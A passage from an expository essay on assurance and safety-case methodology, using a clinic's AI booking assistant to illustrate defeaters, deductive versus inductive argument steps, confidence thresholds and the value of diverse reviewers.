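The engineers instead draw a diagram of the system, which has five components: the chat window, the language model, the memory, the log store and the calendar. They write a sub-claim for each component. The log store is now hard to miss, because people installed it and are paying for it. The engineers notice that the transcripts in it contain patients' names and replace each name with an appointment number.

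Suppose a transcript now reads "I need to see someone about a pregnancy test", followed by an appointment number. Nobody can tell from the log alone who wrote it. The calendar links appointment numbers to names but contains no medical details, and the clinic has authorised support staff to see it so they can repair failed bookings. The sub-claim for each component is true, yet support staff who open both the log and the calendar can find out which patient asked about a pregnancy test.

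A sub-claim for every connection may not catch this either. No data passes between the log store and the calendar, so a wiring diagram has no line between them. The only links are the number that appears in both and the person who can read both. Arguing separately about every combination of components would soon become unmanageable, as it did with risks.

Dividing the claim by group of readers is easier. The sub-claim for each group is that everything its members can read, taken together, reveals no record they are not entitled to see.

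| Breakdown | Names in the log | Log matched with calendar |
|---|---|---|
| By route (replies, calls, memory) | Missed | Missed |
| By component | Found | Missed |
| By component and connection | Found | Missed, because no data passes between them |
| By reader | Found | Found |

The breakdown by reader also needs a side-claim. An adequate one might read:

> Until 30 June 2027, the attached inventory for version 3 lists every place that holds patient data, every connection that carries it and every group of people who can read it, including people who get in without permission. A person can learn a record from the system only by reading it in one of these places or by piecing it together from several. The sub-claims cover every group and everything its members can read. People in different groups do not pool what they have read.

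This is much longer than "there are only three routes", but every sentence gives a reviewer something to dispute. The supplier can compare the inventory with the access settings and its storage bills. It can also enter a made-up patient with an unusual name and complaint, wait a week and search all its systems for both. If either turns up somewhere not in the inventory, the side-claim is false. If neither does, a copy may still exist where the supplier can't search, for example at the company that provides the language model. The last sentence of the side-claim is an assumption, and perhaps a weak one if support staff and receptionists talk to each other every day.

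### Does the step have to be deductive?

If this side-claim and all the sub-claims are true, there can be no disclosure. The step is therefore deductive, as Bloomfield and Rushby require in a finished case, though much GSN practice accepts inductive steps.

The GSN standard supports both views. In defining the notation, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats true sub-claims as "sufficient to establish" the claim above them, and *PLACIDUS* reads GSN the same way. In its advice to reviewers, however, the working group describes assurance arguments as "generally inductive" and asks reviewers to judge whether the premises are strong enough. This includes judging coverage, which is inadequate if an argument about all hazards presents evidence for only some of the known ones.

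The main reason for accepting inductive steps is that somebody can always think of another exception. The working group gives the example of inferring that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 miles an hour. The inference fails if the road is private. If the author adds "on a public road", someone may object that the vehicle could be an ambulance. The working group therefore advises reviewers to use such objections with judgement, to avoid "chasing an unattainable deductive argument". Rushby explains that the philosopher Carl Hempel saw a similar problem in scientific laws. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases it or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such exceptions is indefinite.

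Cost is another reason. According to *PLACIDUS*, the ideal way to verify the steps is to put them into formal logic, but this is expensive. McGeorge and Glomsrud report that assurance cases in industry easily become too rigorous and hard to maintain. They still want a written justification for every step, and regard the conclusion's validity as undefined without one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, reply that a step whose sub-claims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion is either fallacious or missing some sub-claims. Because the missing sub-claims are unnamed, nobody is responsible for finding them. Bloomfield and Rushby want doubt to appear only in the evidence, in explicit assumptions and in risks that somebody has accepted. This also keeps the arithmetic valid, because the theorem about adding up doubts applies only to deductive steps, and an inductive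 step adds a further doubt that nobody has estimated.

Rushby came to this view gradually. In 2015 he still described assurance cases as inductive, but complained that there was no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess inductive arguments. By 2020 he "emphatically" rejected the idea that complexity and uncertainty rule out deductive ones. For Hempel's problem, as for hazards, his answer is to write down the assumptions the step needs and give evidence that they are enough.

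*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* allows both deductive and inductive steps, provided that the deductive ones are valid and the inductive ones reach a threshold of probability or credibility set in advance. Such a threshold could work for a step based on test results, but it is less clear how anyone would measure whether a list of routes is 95 per cent likely to be complete.

Both sides can agree that the form of the step doesn't change how much anyone knows. If a hazard team has a one in ten chance of having missed something serious, that chance is the same whether the author marks the step as inductive or asserts that the list is complete and cites the team's report. Rushby insists that moving the doubt into the claim of completeness "is not a trick", because the author now has to justify that claim openly. He has the better argument when it comes to finding gaps, because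 a reviewer of a deductive step has a definite task, which is to describe a situation where W and all the sub-claims are true but P is false. For the breakdown by component, the employee who reads both the log and the calendar is such a situation if the side-claim covers only the five components and their connections. A reviewer who can't find one can then challenge W itself, for instance by asking who compiled the inventory. The author of an inductive step could fairly answer the same objection by saying that the list was never meant to be complete, but the gap would remain.

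The deductive style can also mislead readers. When a case supports the claim "all hazards have been identified" with a HAZOP report, a reader may mistake a careful search for proof that no hazards were missed. A reviewer who expects the argument to be inductive may be more inclined to keep looking.

For some claims, nobody can support the side-claim W that a deductive step would need. Rushby's approach requires the possibilities to be knowable and enumerable. He thinks they are when engineers design commercial aircraft, but sees a challenge in machine-learned software, whose internal structure may be opaque, and in settings such as busy roads. He suggests gathering some of the evidence while the system is running. The booking assistant's supplier can list the places where it keeps data, but not everything a patient might type. If an argument depends on covering every possible message, the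 supplier should present that side-claim as a residual doubt for the clinic's director to accept or reject.

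## Using doubts to test completeness

An author can have good reasons for believing that a breakdown covers everything and still be wrong. Another way to test a case is to list every reason people can think of why it might fail, investigate each one, and revise the case wherever a doubt proves justified. Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion for when to stop is indefeasibility, which they borrowed from epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge.

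### Where the standard comes from

Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, so that a person knows something if she believes it, has good reason to, and is right. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, but Rushby explains the problem with an older one from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that this is the time. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Alice has a justified true belief, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time.

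One repair is to require that the belief have no defeaters. A defeater here is a claim that would leave Alice's belief unjustified if she came to accept it, such as "that clock has stopped". A justified belief with no defeaters is called indefeasible.

This repair has a problem too. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother claims that Tom is away and that the thief was his identical twin. Her claim would defeat our belief if we heard it, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. Philosophers therefore have to allow for defeaters of defeaters, with no obvious place to stop.

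Only an omniscient being could be certain that no defeater exists, so Rushby leaves the philosophical debate there and settles for a test that people can apply. He counts a case as indefeasible if its authors cannot imagine any new information that would make them withdraw their conclusion. He uses this test to find what is missing from a case, and deals separately with evidence that is present but weak.

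All testing is incomplete, so it matters whether more testing could address a doubt. The booking assistant's supplier ran 2,000 test chats and could have run 20,000. Rushby calls this a "graduated" weakness, which engineers can manage by doing more of the same. He calls a defeater "noetic" if it removes the whole basis for the evidence. If the supplier tested the wrong version of the assistant, another 18,000 chats with that version would not help. Indefeasibility requires authors to manage graduated weaknesses and eliminate noetic defeaters.

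### What happens to a doubt

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to handle doubts within a case. A reviewer can attach a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to any claim, argument step or item of evidence. Until somebody deals with the doubt, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the assistant may be safe even if the argument for its safety has a gap.

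Somebody then turns the doubt into a specific defeater and investigates it, if necessary by writing a small case for or against it. For example, the test log refuted the IT manager's doubt about the version. The worry that support staff could match the log with the calendar was justified, or "sustained", so either the system or the case had to change. If the supplier replaces the appointment numbers in the log with random numbers that appear nowhere else, the defeater no longer applies to the new version. The director may accept the weekly update of the access list as a residual doubt.

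Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping old defeaters on file with an explanation of how each was handled, because later reviewers are likely to have the same doubts. They admit that people disagree about whether reviewers should see this history, and one colleague says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate".

A defeater can also have a defeater. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has installed a light, and the case that it works has three sub-claims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. A reviewer objects that these are not enough, because any of the three might work now and fail soon. Someone answers with a second-level defeater, that the bulb is an LED and will last for years. This answers the worry about the bulb but not about the switch or the wiring, so the reviewer's objection remains open and the top-level claim unsupported.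 The reviewer had objected to the list of sub-claims, but the gap was in the top-level claim. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that the author should revise the case to define "OK" as working now and for some specified time afterwards.

A second-level defeater has to contribute something new. If one person says the list is incomplete and another replies only that it is complete, the discussion has made no progress.

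### How much residual doubt is too much?

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, meaning the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its severity. A doubt is significant if its risk alone exceeds the agreed threshold, and it must then be removed or reduced. A minor doubt is below the threshold on its own, but many of them together might exceed it. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when added together.

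In a deductive case, residual doubts add up in the same way as the doubts about a single breakdown:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(coverage doubts) + P(evidence doubts) + P(reasoning doubts),

where coverage doubts concern whether the sub-claims are enough, reasoning doubts concern whether each step applies to this system, and each term is the combined probability that doubts of that kind are justified. Suppose the supplier accepts ten minor doubts, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of making the top-level claim false. The total is at most 5 per cent, which the director might tolerate. With a hundred such doubts the limit is 50 per cent. Authors who accept minor doubts one at a time, each for a sensible reason, could therefore end up with a case that nobody should accept.

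The formula holds only if the authors have identified every residual doubt. An unrecorded doubt adds nothing to the calculated total, however serious it is.

### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers build the whole assurance case by raising doubts and refuting them. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein turned this idea into an assurance method called eliminative argumentation. Engineers who use it try to refute the claim that a system is unsafe, rather than argue directly that it is safe.

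The two approaches are equivalent in classical logic but encourage different habits. An engineer who has to support "the assistant does not disclose records" will look for transcripts with no disclosures. If she has to refute "the assistant discloses records", she must first ask how it might do so. She still needs a reason to think she has listed all the ways. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that arguments over hazards in general show only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

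Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein use the three kinds of defeater introduced earlier. The philosopher John Pollock had distinguished rebutting defeaters (against a claim) from undercutting ones (against an inference), and Weinstock and his colleagues added undermining defeaters (against evidence). Their method also includes a score, which is the number of defeaters eliminated (i) out of the number identified (n).

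Suppose the supplier's engineers have found and eliminated the defeaters in the first six rows of this table. The clinic then asks a former hospital help desk manager to review the case, and she adds the last three.

| Kind | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A patient has a screenshot of somebody else's appointment. | Eliminated: it came from the clinic's old booking system. |
| Rebutting | Support staff can match the log with the calendar by appointment number. | Eliminated: the log now uses random numbers. |
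| Undermining | The transcripts come from version 2. | Eliminated: the test log shows version 3. |
| Undermining | The testers kept only some of the transcripts. | Eliminated: the server also counted 2,000 chats. |
| Undercutting | The test system had different settings from the live one. | Eliminated: an engineer compared the settings. |
| Undercutting | The testers did not use a real intruder's tricks. | Eliminated: a security firm repeated the tests using known attacks. |
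| Rebutting | Support staff can match the log with the calendar by the time of each booking. | Open |
| Undermining | The testers did not count it as a disclosure when the assistant revealed that somebody was a patient. | Open |
| Undercutting | All the test chats were in English. | Open |

The score fell from six of six to six of nine after the reviewer read about the assistant. The clinic now knows more about the assistant, but the assistant itself has not changed, so the score cannot be the probability that it is safe.

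The score measures the share of listed doubts that the engineers have eliminated. It helps with planning because it shows the director that three jobs remain. But it treats all doubts as equally important, and it depends on how people word them. If the engineers split the doubt about a real intruder's tricks into ten, one for each known attack, the score rises from six of nine to fifteen of eighteen without any new work. The score also handles accepted doubts poorly. The table leaves out the doubt about the weekly update of the access list, which the director may accept but nobody can eliminate. If the engineers counted it, they could never reach a perfect score, even for a case that met all four conditions for completeness.

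The score also creates a bad incentive, because a project manager who must report a perfect score has a strong reason not to invite the help-desk manager. It would be better to report the two numbers separately, along with who contributed the doubts and how long they spent looking for them.

### Counter-cases

A list of defeaters is a set of separate objections that the case's authors can answer one by one. A counter-case is itself an argument, whose top-level claim is that the original case's conclusion, or something that conclusion depends on, is false or unsupported. Its author has to support this claim with sub-claims and evidence.

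Bloomfield and Rushby call a version of this a counterargument. They suggest it for developers who are struggling to support a claim, since trying to establish the opposite may teach them something. They also suggest it for people writing a large case who find another team's part of it unpersuasive.

A counter-case can expose combinations of defeaters that a list misses. In the earlier example, a slow calendar sometimes loads the previous patient's record, and a trick makes the assistant print everything it has loaded. Each has a good answer when listed as a separate defeater. Someone writing a counter-case to show that an outsider can read a stranger's record has to describe how the outsider would do it from start to finish, so they are much more likely to put the two together.

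Completeness is also much less of a burden for the author of a counter-case. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that an argument for safety usually joins its sub-claims with "and", while an argument against it usually joins them with "or". The supplier has to deal with every route by which a record could escape, but the counter-case's author needs only one route that works and does not have to show that her list of routes is complete. She can also succeed without finding a leak, by showing that the supplier's evidence does not support its claim. A failed counter-case is much less informative, because the assistant may be safe or the author may have stopped looking too soon.

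### Catalogues and cards

Reviewers who run out of doubts to raise can use doubts that other people have recorded. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with defeaters. They often found partial cases that did not mention any. Their final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments their own team had written for small drones. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently, and the team then sorted them into seven categories. The drone examples below are theirs, slightly reworded, and the booking examples are invented.

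| Category | Doubt about a drone | Doubt about the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | It receives a signal on the ground but may not in the air. | Each component is safe but the whole may not be. |
| Contextual | The pilot may miscalculate the length of the mission. | A patient may leave a chat open on a shared computer. |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests did not include turbulence. | The test chats did not include any in Polish. |
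| Requirements engineering | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system. | Nobody decided whether an appointment time counts as a record. |
| Structural | There is no backup transmitter. | One password opens both the log and the calendar. |
| Adversarial | Somebody may jam the radio link. | Somebody may sign in as a neighbour. |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence may stop the drone avoiding an obstacle. | The language model may answer the same question differently next time. |

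The categories vary greatly in detail. The one for logical fallacies has 18 subtypes, taken from an earlier taxonomy. The adversarial one has only malicious intent, and Gohar and colleagues refer readers to specialised catalogues of attacks. A reviewer of the booking assistant would need one of those catalogues, because the main danger there is people trying to access other people's records. The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", with the example that an unforeseen phenomenon might confuse the drone's obstacle detector. This is a useful reminder, but it doesn't work as a defeater because no one can investigate it.

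Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and their categories overlap. They also warn that a fixed list could limit reviewers' creativity, especially with new kinds of system. They left user tests for later work, so they did not measure whether reviewers find more gaps with the taxonomy.

A later proposal, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), deals with how to document a doubt once someone has found it. It presents 16 criteria for good documentation, drawn from 46 papers and the team's own experience, and turns them into a form organised around what, why, who, when, where and how. The form covers the assumptions behind the doubt, the expertise of whoever raised it, what would trigger it, and any risk left after the fix. Many published doubts, or "defeaters", lack much of this information, and some amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

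Their first case study concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument relied on several sensors compensating for one another's mistakes. According to the card, poorly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce one another's errors, leaving the drone switching between "avoid" and "ignore". In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. The card lists the delay as more than 1.5 seconds and as a breach of a two-second limit. A delay of more than 1.5 seconds does not necessarily exceed two seconds, so a reviewer would want to know how the limit was broken, but without the card she might never have seen the figures.

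The second case study is a circuit made of DNA, a technology that might one day help deliver drugs inside the body. The claim was that the circuit reliably records the order in which its inputs arrive. The tolerances came from idealised conditions, but in the laboratory changes in concentration shifted the timing. Filling in the card revealed unstated assumptions about reaction speeds in the original argument.

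Gohar and colleagues applied the cards themselves, so the case studies show that the cards can work for two very different systems but not that other people would use them well. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many harmless doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Presenting those doubts on well-organized cards could make the selection more convincing.

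### Which doubts to tackle first, and how much is enough

The help-desk manager has left the supplier with three open doubts and perhaps not much time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes four factors for deciding the order:

- how much the doubt could change the probability of the top-level claim;
- whether it threatens the logic of the argument;
- how likely it is to turn out to be justified;
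- how much work it would take to resolve.

The doubt about booking times should probably come first, because it is likely to be justified, it would make a sub-claim false, and an engineer could check it in an hour. Testing in other languages would take weeks, so the clinic might open the chat only in English until that is done.

These factors help with the order but don't determine when to stop. According to the same paper, the work can stop when the argument is logically sound and complete and there is enough confidence in its top-level claim. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance work each level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves.

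The paper tried to quantify confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, one with only seven components. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in the claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The paper expresses doubt that developers could justify such figures for components that depend on judgements about the future, and a full case has far more than seven components. Such a threshold may work for a booking assistant. For the most serious harms, the paper leaves open whether any practical method could reach the confidence required.

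### Can the questioning ever end?

Reviewers can only write down doubts that occur to them. Rushby's test is that the authors cannot imagine any new information that would change their conclusion, so a team with little imagination will pass it sooner. A very imaginative reviewer can delay passing it by raising far-fetched doubts, such as whether a burglar might photograph the receptionist's screen or somebody might bribe the company that makes the calendar.

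Rushby has a good reply to the second problem. He says that only credible doubts count, and that managers should screen proposed defeaters for relevance before anyone spends time on them. He also expects the work to get easier as a case matures, because most new objections will resemble old ones that have already been answered. Authors also don't have to eliminate every remaining doubt. For example, the director can decide that burglars with cameras are a risk the clinic already accepts, and record that decision.

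These replies help the unimaginative team less. The people who decide which doubts are credible will often be the same people who overlooked something, and the director cannot accept a risk that nobody has mentioned to her. Bloomfield and Rushby write that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about", but inspecting a case cannot rule out such doubts. Rushby grants that nobody can be sure of having identified every assumption.

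A track record would be a more objective check. Rushby suggests reading 90 per cent confidence in a case as a prediction that, of ten systems evaluated in the same way, at most one will ever have a critical failure. There are decades of experience to support such a prediction for aircraft software, but almost none for the first few AI systems to go through a new kind of evaluation.

More time won't necessarily help either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for assumptions that people hold without knowing it. The supplier's engineers removed the names and then the appointment numbers from the log, but they left the times, because every log has times. They could have questioned their case for another month without seeing a problem. But the help-desk manager had spent years finding patients' bookings by asking roughly when they had called. Rushby's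 remedy of several reviewers with different points of view could help, and if the reviewers work separately, the overlap between their lists may give a rough idea of how much they have all missed.

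## Why several reviewers find more gaps than one

The help-desk manager spotted the problem with booking times after the supplier's engineers had repaired the log twice and missed it both times. It is tempting to conclude that more reviewers are always better, but this depends on four premises:

1. Every reviewer misses some gaps.
2. Different reviewers miss different gaps.
3. When one reviewer finds a real gap, the finding survives discussion with the others.
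4. Somebody repairs the gaps that survive discussion.

A second engineer is useful only if they find something the first missed, so four engineers who all overlook the booking times are no better than one. The help-desk manager's discovery helps patients only if the engineers accept it and update the log.

### Everyone misses something

A reviewer misses some gaps because she never reads the part of the case that contains them. Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to understand the overall argument and take "deep dives" into areas of particular interest, rather than examine every detail. An assessor doing this might check the booking assistant's access settings thoroughly and never open the memory tests. The case may not show what she skipped. In the software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe for drawing assurance cases, an argument step counts as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater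 to it, so a step that nobody has read looks the same as one that three people have checked.

Confirmation bias can distort a reviewer's judgement even of the parts she reads carefully, because it also affects how people interpret ambiguous evidence. In the chat where a man asks about his neighbour and learns that she has an appointment on Tuesday, a tester who expects the assistant to pass may notice that the reply contains no medical details and mark the transcript as clean, probably without realising her mistake. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

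### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases invite confirmation bias, and she argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She began studying them while advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, because many people were proposing them as the solution for American offshore drilling.

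In the slides for her talk *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson writes that it is always possible to argue that a system is safe, and to produce some evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. People whose goal is to prove safety, she says, will focus on the evidence for it. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion about a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) adds that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases. This suggests that a second reader may only repeat the first one's mistake.

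Leveson would rather have regulators prescribe what developers must do, based on what has worked before. In a later message, Leveson says that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose which information to show the regulator. Leveson is right about the choice of analyses, but people still have to carry them out. A HAZOP team that must apply the guide word "other than" to the calendar can still dismiss the worrying answer as far-fetched.

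Her evidence is that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect. This supports her view of authors more than her view of reviewers, since it doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers caught in other cases. She also cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, and says the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes passages from the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, that support a narrower conclusion. Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "riddled with errors" and said it had missed the key dangers, but he also said that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

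Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is real. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, disputes much of Leveson's paper, including an unsourced statement that accident rates are higher in some industries that use safety cases. But he agrees that she makes important points about the bias, and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) also call this criticism credible, though they reject others, such as the charge that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

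In Hawkins's method, whoever writes the case looks for possible challenges to each level of the argument and deals with them before developing the next. In his example of an insulin pump, the author divides the risks into low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and has to question this list before developing any of its three branches. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly more than once. Squair (2014), writing in the same mailing-list discussion as Leveson, wants reviewers to treat a safety case as a scientific hypothesis and challenge it with their own methods and evidence. He would trust a case more if its author had turned it into an argument for why the system is unsafe.

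A few engineers doubt that the bias is as strong as Leveson thinks. Ladkin (2014), also in *NYTimes*, asks why the people who check aircraft designs for the American regulator don't suffer badly from it. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a later discussion on the same list, he says he knows companies that present the same cases for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and that he sees no systematic bias among the assessors. This is one person's impression, and members of a profession would find it hard to see a bias they all share. Another engineer in the same discussion describes how he set out to argue that an emergency door release, which an inquiry into a rail accident had recommended, made a passenger train safer. His evidence showed that the train was safer without it, and he gave up the claim. So a person can overcome the bias, at least when the evidence is clear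 and he is willing to look at it.

Leveson and her critics therefore agree on the first premise, that every reviewer misses something, but disagree about whether other people can make up for it. Leveson's own account of the bias gives a reason to think they can. If people favour whichever conclusion they set out to reach, a reviewer whose job is to write a counter-case will favour evidence that the system is unsafe. That reviewer is no less biased than the author, but in the opposite direction. Reviewers who all hope to approve the system don't have this advantage.

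Leveson, a critic of safety cases, says few objective studies have tested whether they work, and Habli and colleagues, who support them, also call the evidence for their value poor. In his exchange with Leveson, Andrew Rae of the University of York proposed that researchers test reviewers directly. They could measure which kinds of error reviewers are good or bad at finding, and whether telling reviewers that a system is probably safe makes them worse at finding errors.

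### The arithmetic of blind spots

Suppose several reviewers examine a case separately. Write p(i, j) for the probability that reviewer i finds gap j. A gap escapes the team only if every reviewer misses it. If the reviewers work independently, the probability of this is the product of their separate probabilities of missing it. For n reviewers,

expected share found = 1 − average over all gaps j of [(1 − p(1, j)) × (1 − p(2, j)) × … × (1 − p(n, j))].

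Suppose half the gaps in the booking case are technical, such as a wrong access setting, and half concern the clinic, such as what support staff can work out from booking times. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three teams of four reviewers. Each reviewer finds 30 per cent of the gaps on average.

| Team | Chance that all four miss a technical gap | Chance that all four miss a clinic gap | Expected share found |
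|---|---|---|---|
| Four generalists (0.30 for every gap) | 0.70⁴ = 0.24 | 0.70⁴ = 0.24 | 76% |
| Four engineers (0.55 for technical gaps, 0.05 for clinic gaps) | 0.45⁴ = 0.04 | 0.95⁴ = 0.81 | 57% |
| Two engineers and two clinic workers (with the engineers' strengths reversed) | 0.45² × 0.95² = 0.18 | 0.95² × 0.45² = 0.18 | 82% |

Together, the four engineers find almost all the technical gaps, but they find most of them several times. The first two catch 80 per cent between them, so the other two can add few more, and all four are poor at finding non-technical gaps.

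Adding a fifth engineer to a team of four raises the share of gaps found from 57 to 60 per cent. Replacing one of the four engineers with a clinic worker instead raises it to 76 per cent. One engineer and one clinic worker together find as many gaps as four engineers. The supplier would need 20 engineers to match the mixed team of four.

In these examples, having reviewers with different blind spots matters more than having many reviewers. This is useful when reviewers are scarce. Leveson reports that Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500, or about one for every 58. A regulator with so few inspectors can't send four to each installation, but it may be able to choose a second inspector who knows different things from the first.

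The mixed team does not always find more gaps. If nine gaps in ten were technical, the four engineers would find 88 per cent of all gaps and the mixed team still 82, although the engineers would miss most of the clinic gaps. The director rarely knows the proportions in advance, and the calculation gives a trivial gap the same weight as one that exposes every patient's record. She has good reason to prefer the mixed team if the gaps that engineers overlook could do serious harm.

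### Why working separately is not enough

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write programs to do the same job. The programs run side by side so that one can make up for another's fault. If each program fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, two programs fail together on only 1 in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this figure is too optimistic. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers who have never met may still make mistakes on the same ones. Write q for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The probability that two separately written programs both fail on it is q². Averaging over all inputs gives

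average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. Two programs written in isolation therefore fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

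This formula applies to gaps as well as inputs. An engineer misses a technical gap with probability 0.45 and a clinic gap with probability 0.95, an average of 0.70. If all gaps were equally hard to find, two engineers would both miss 0.70², or 49 per cent, of them. The variance in difficulty adds 6.25 percentage points, so they both miss about 55 per cent. This figure stays the same even if the engineers work in separate buildings and never discuss the case.

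Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that teams develop by different methods. The covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. If one method does well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. An engineer and a clinic worker both miss about 43 per cent of the gaps (49 minus 6.25). In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the same theory to combining different ways of finding faults in a single program, which is much closer to reviewing a case. The paper is about techniques rather than people, which suggests that one reviewer could get some of the benefit by going through a case twice with two very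 different methods.

The theory explains when variety should help, but the benefit is hard to quantify. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using different versions of software increases reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much, and they find that any particular system is still hard to evaluate. Similarly, the clinic's director can see that her reviewers have different jobs, but not how often they will miss the same gaps.

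Job titles can be a misleading guide to whether two reviewers will find different gaps. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study biases in safety management, note that every theory of safety directs attention to some issues and away from others. Two consultants from rival firms may have learned the same theory and ask much the same questions, while a receptionist and a nurse at the same clinic may notice quite different things.

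### Does variety matter more than skill?

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". Under certain conditions, a group of problem-solvers picked at random from a large and varied pool does better than a group of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content and follows almost directly from its assumptions. One assumption is that whenever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it. In a review, this would mean that for each gap, the pool includes somebody who can find it, and the director has no way of knowing whether that is true.

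The detection model supports the more modest claim that a weaker reviewer can improve a team by knowing about something the others are bad at. Suppose the supplier replaces one of its four engineers with a receptionist who is new to reviewing. She finds 30 per cent of the clinic gaps and 5 per cent of the technical ones, so on average she is little more than half as good as the engineer she replaces. The share of gaps the team finds still rises from 57 to 66 per cent. If the replacement is instead a junior engineer who finds 5 per cent of the clinic gaps and 30 per cent of the technical ones, the share falls to 56 per cent. A person who differed from the engineers in some other way, but knew no more about clinics than they do, would add very little.

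### Findings that only one person made

The formula counts a gap as found if any reviewer finds it, but a team may drop a point that only one member can see, especially if it is outside everyone else's experience.

Keeping only the findings that at least two members made independently hurts a mixed team most. In the team of two engineers and two clinic workers, 57 per cent of the gaps found are noticed by only one member, compared with about a third among the four engineers. Under this seemingly prudent rule, the share of gaps that the mixed team finds would fall from 82 to 35 per cent. The engineers' share would fall from 57 to 39 per cent, leaving them slightly ahead of the mixed team.

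Software that takes a majority vote among several programs has a similar weakness, because a correct program is outvoted if most of the others make the same mistake. In the journal version of their work, Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition that must hold for several versions to be a better strategy than one. Reviewers do not need to vote. An engineer can try matching the log with the calendar by booking time to find out whether support staff could do it.

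Averaging the reviewers' opinions is risky for the same reason. Suppose three reviewers have 95 per cent confidence in the booking case, and a fourth, the help-desk manager, has 20 per cent because she knows how to match the records. The average is about 76 per cent, which matches none of their views and omits the reason for hers. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that assessors' confidence in the same evidence may vary greatly. A large difference is a good reason to ask each reviewer what they know.

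Bloomfield and Rushby's rules for handling doubts protect a lone finding well, because anyone who wants to dismiss it must justify doing so, however many other reviewers are satisfied. Discussion is still useful, because some findings are false alarms, and a reviewer who doesn't know the system will probably raise more of them. But the team may also dismiss a true finding for a bad reason, such as pressure to agree.

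A team can lose some findings this way and still do better than a single reviewer. The four engineers would have to lose almost half of their findings before they did no better than a single engineer who lost none. The mixed team would have to lose more than 60 per cent.

### From finding to repair

Finding a gap does not make the assistant safer until somebody repairs it, and the repair can fail. Both of the engineers' changes to the log fixed the problem as described but left another way to learn the same information.

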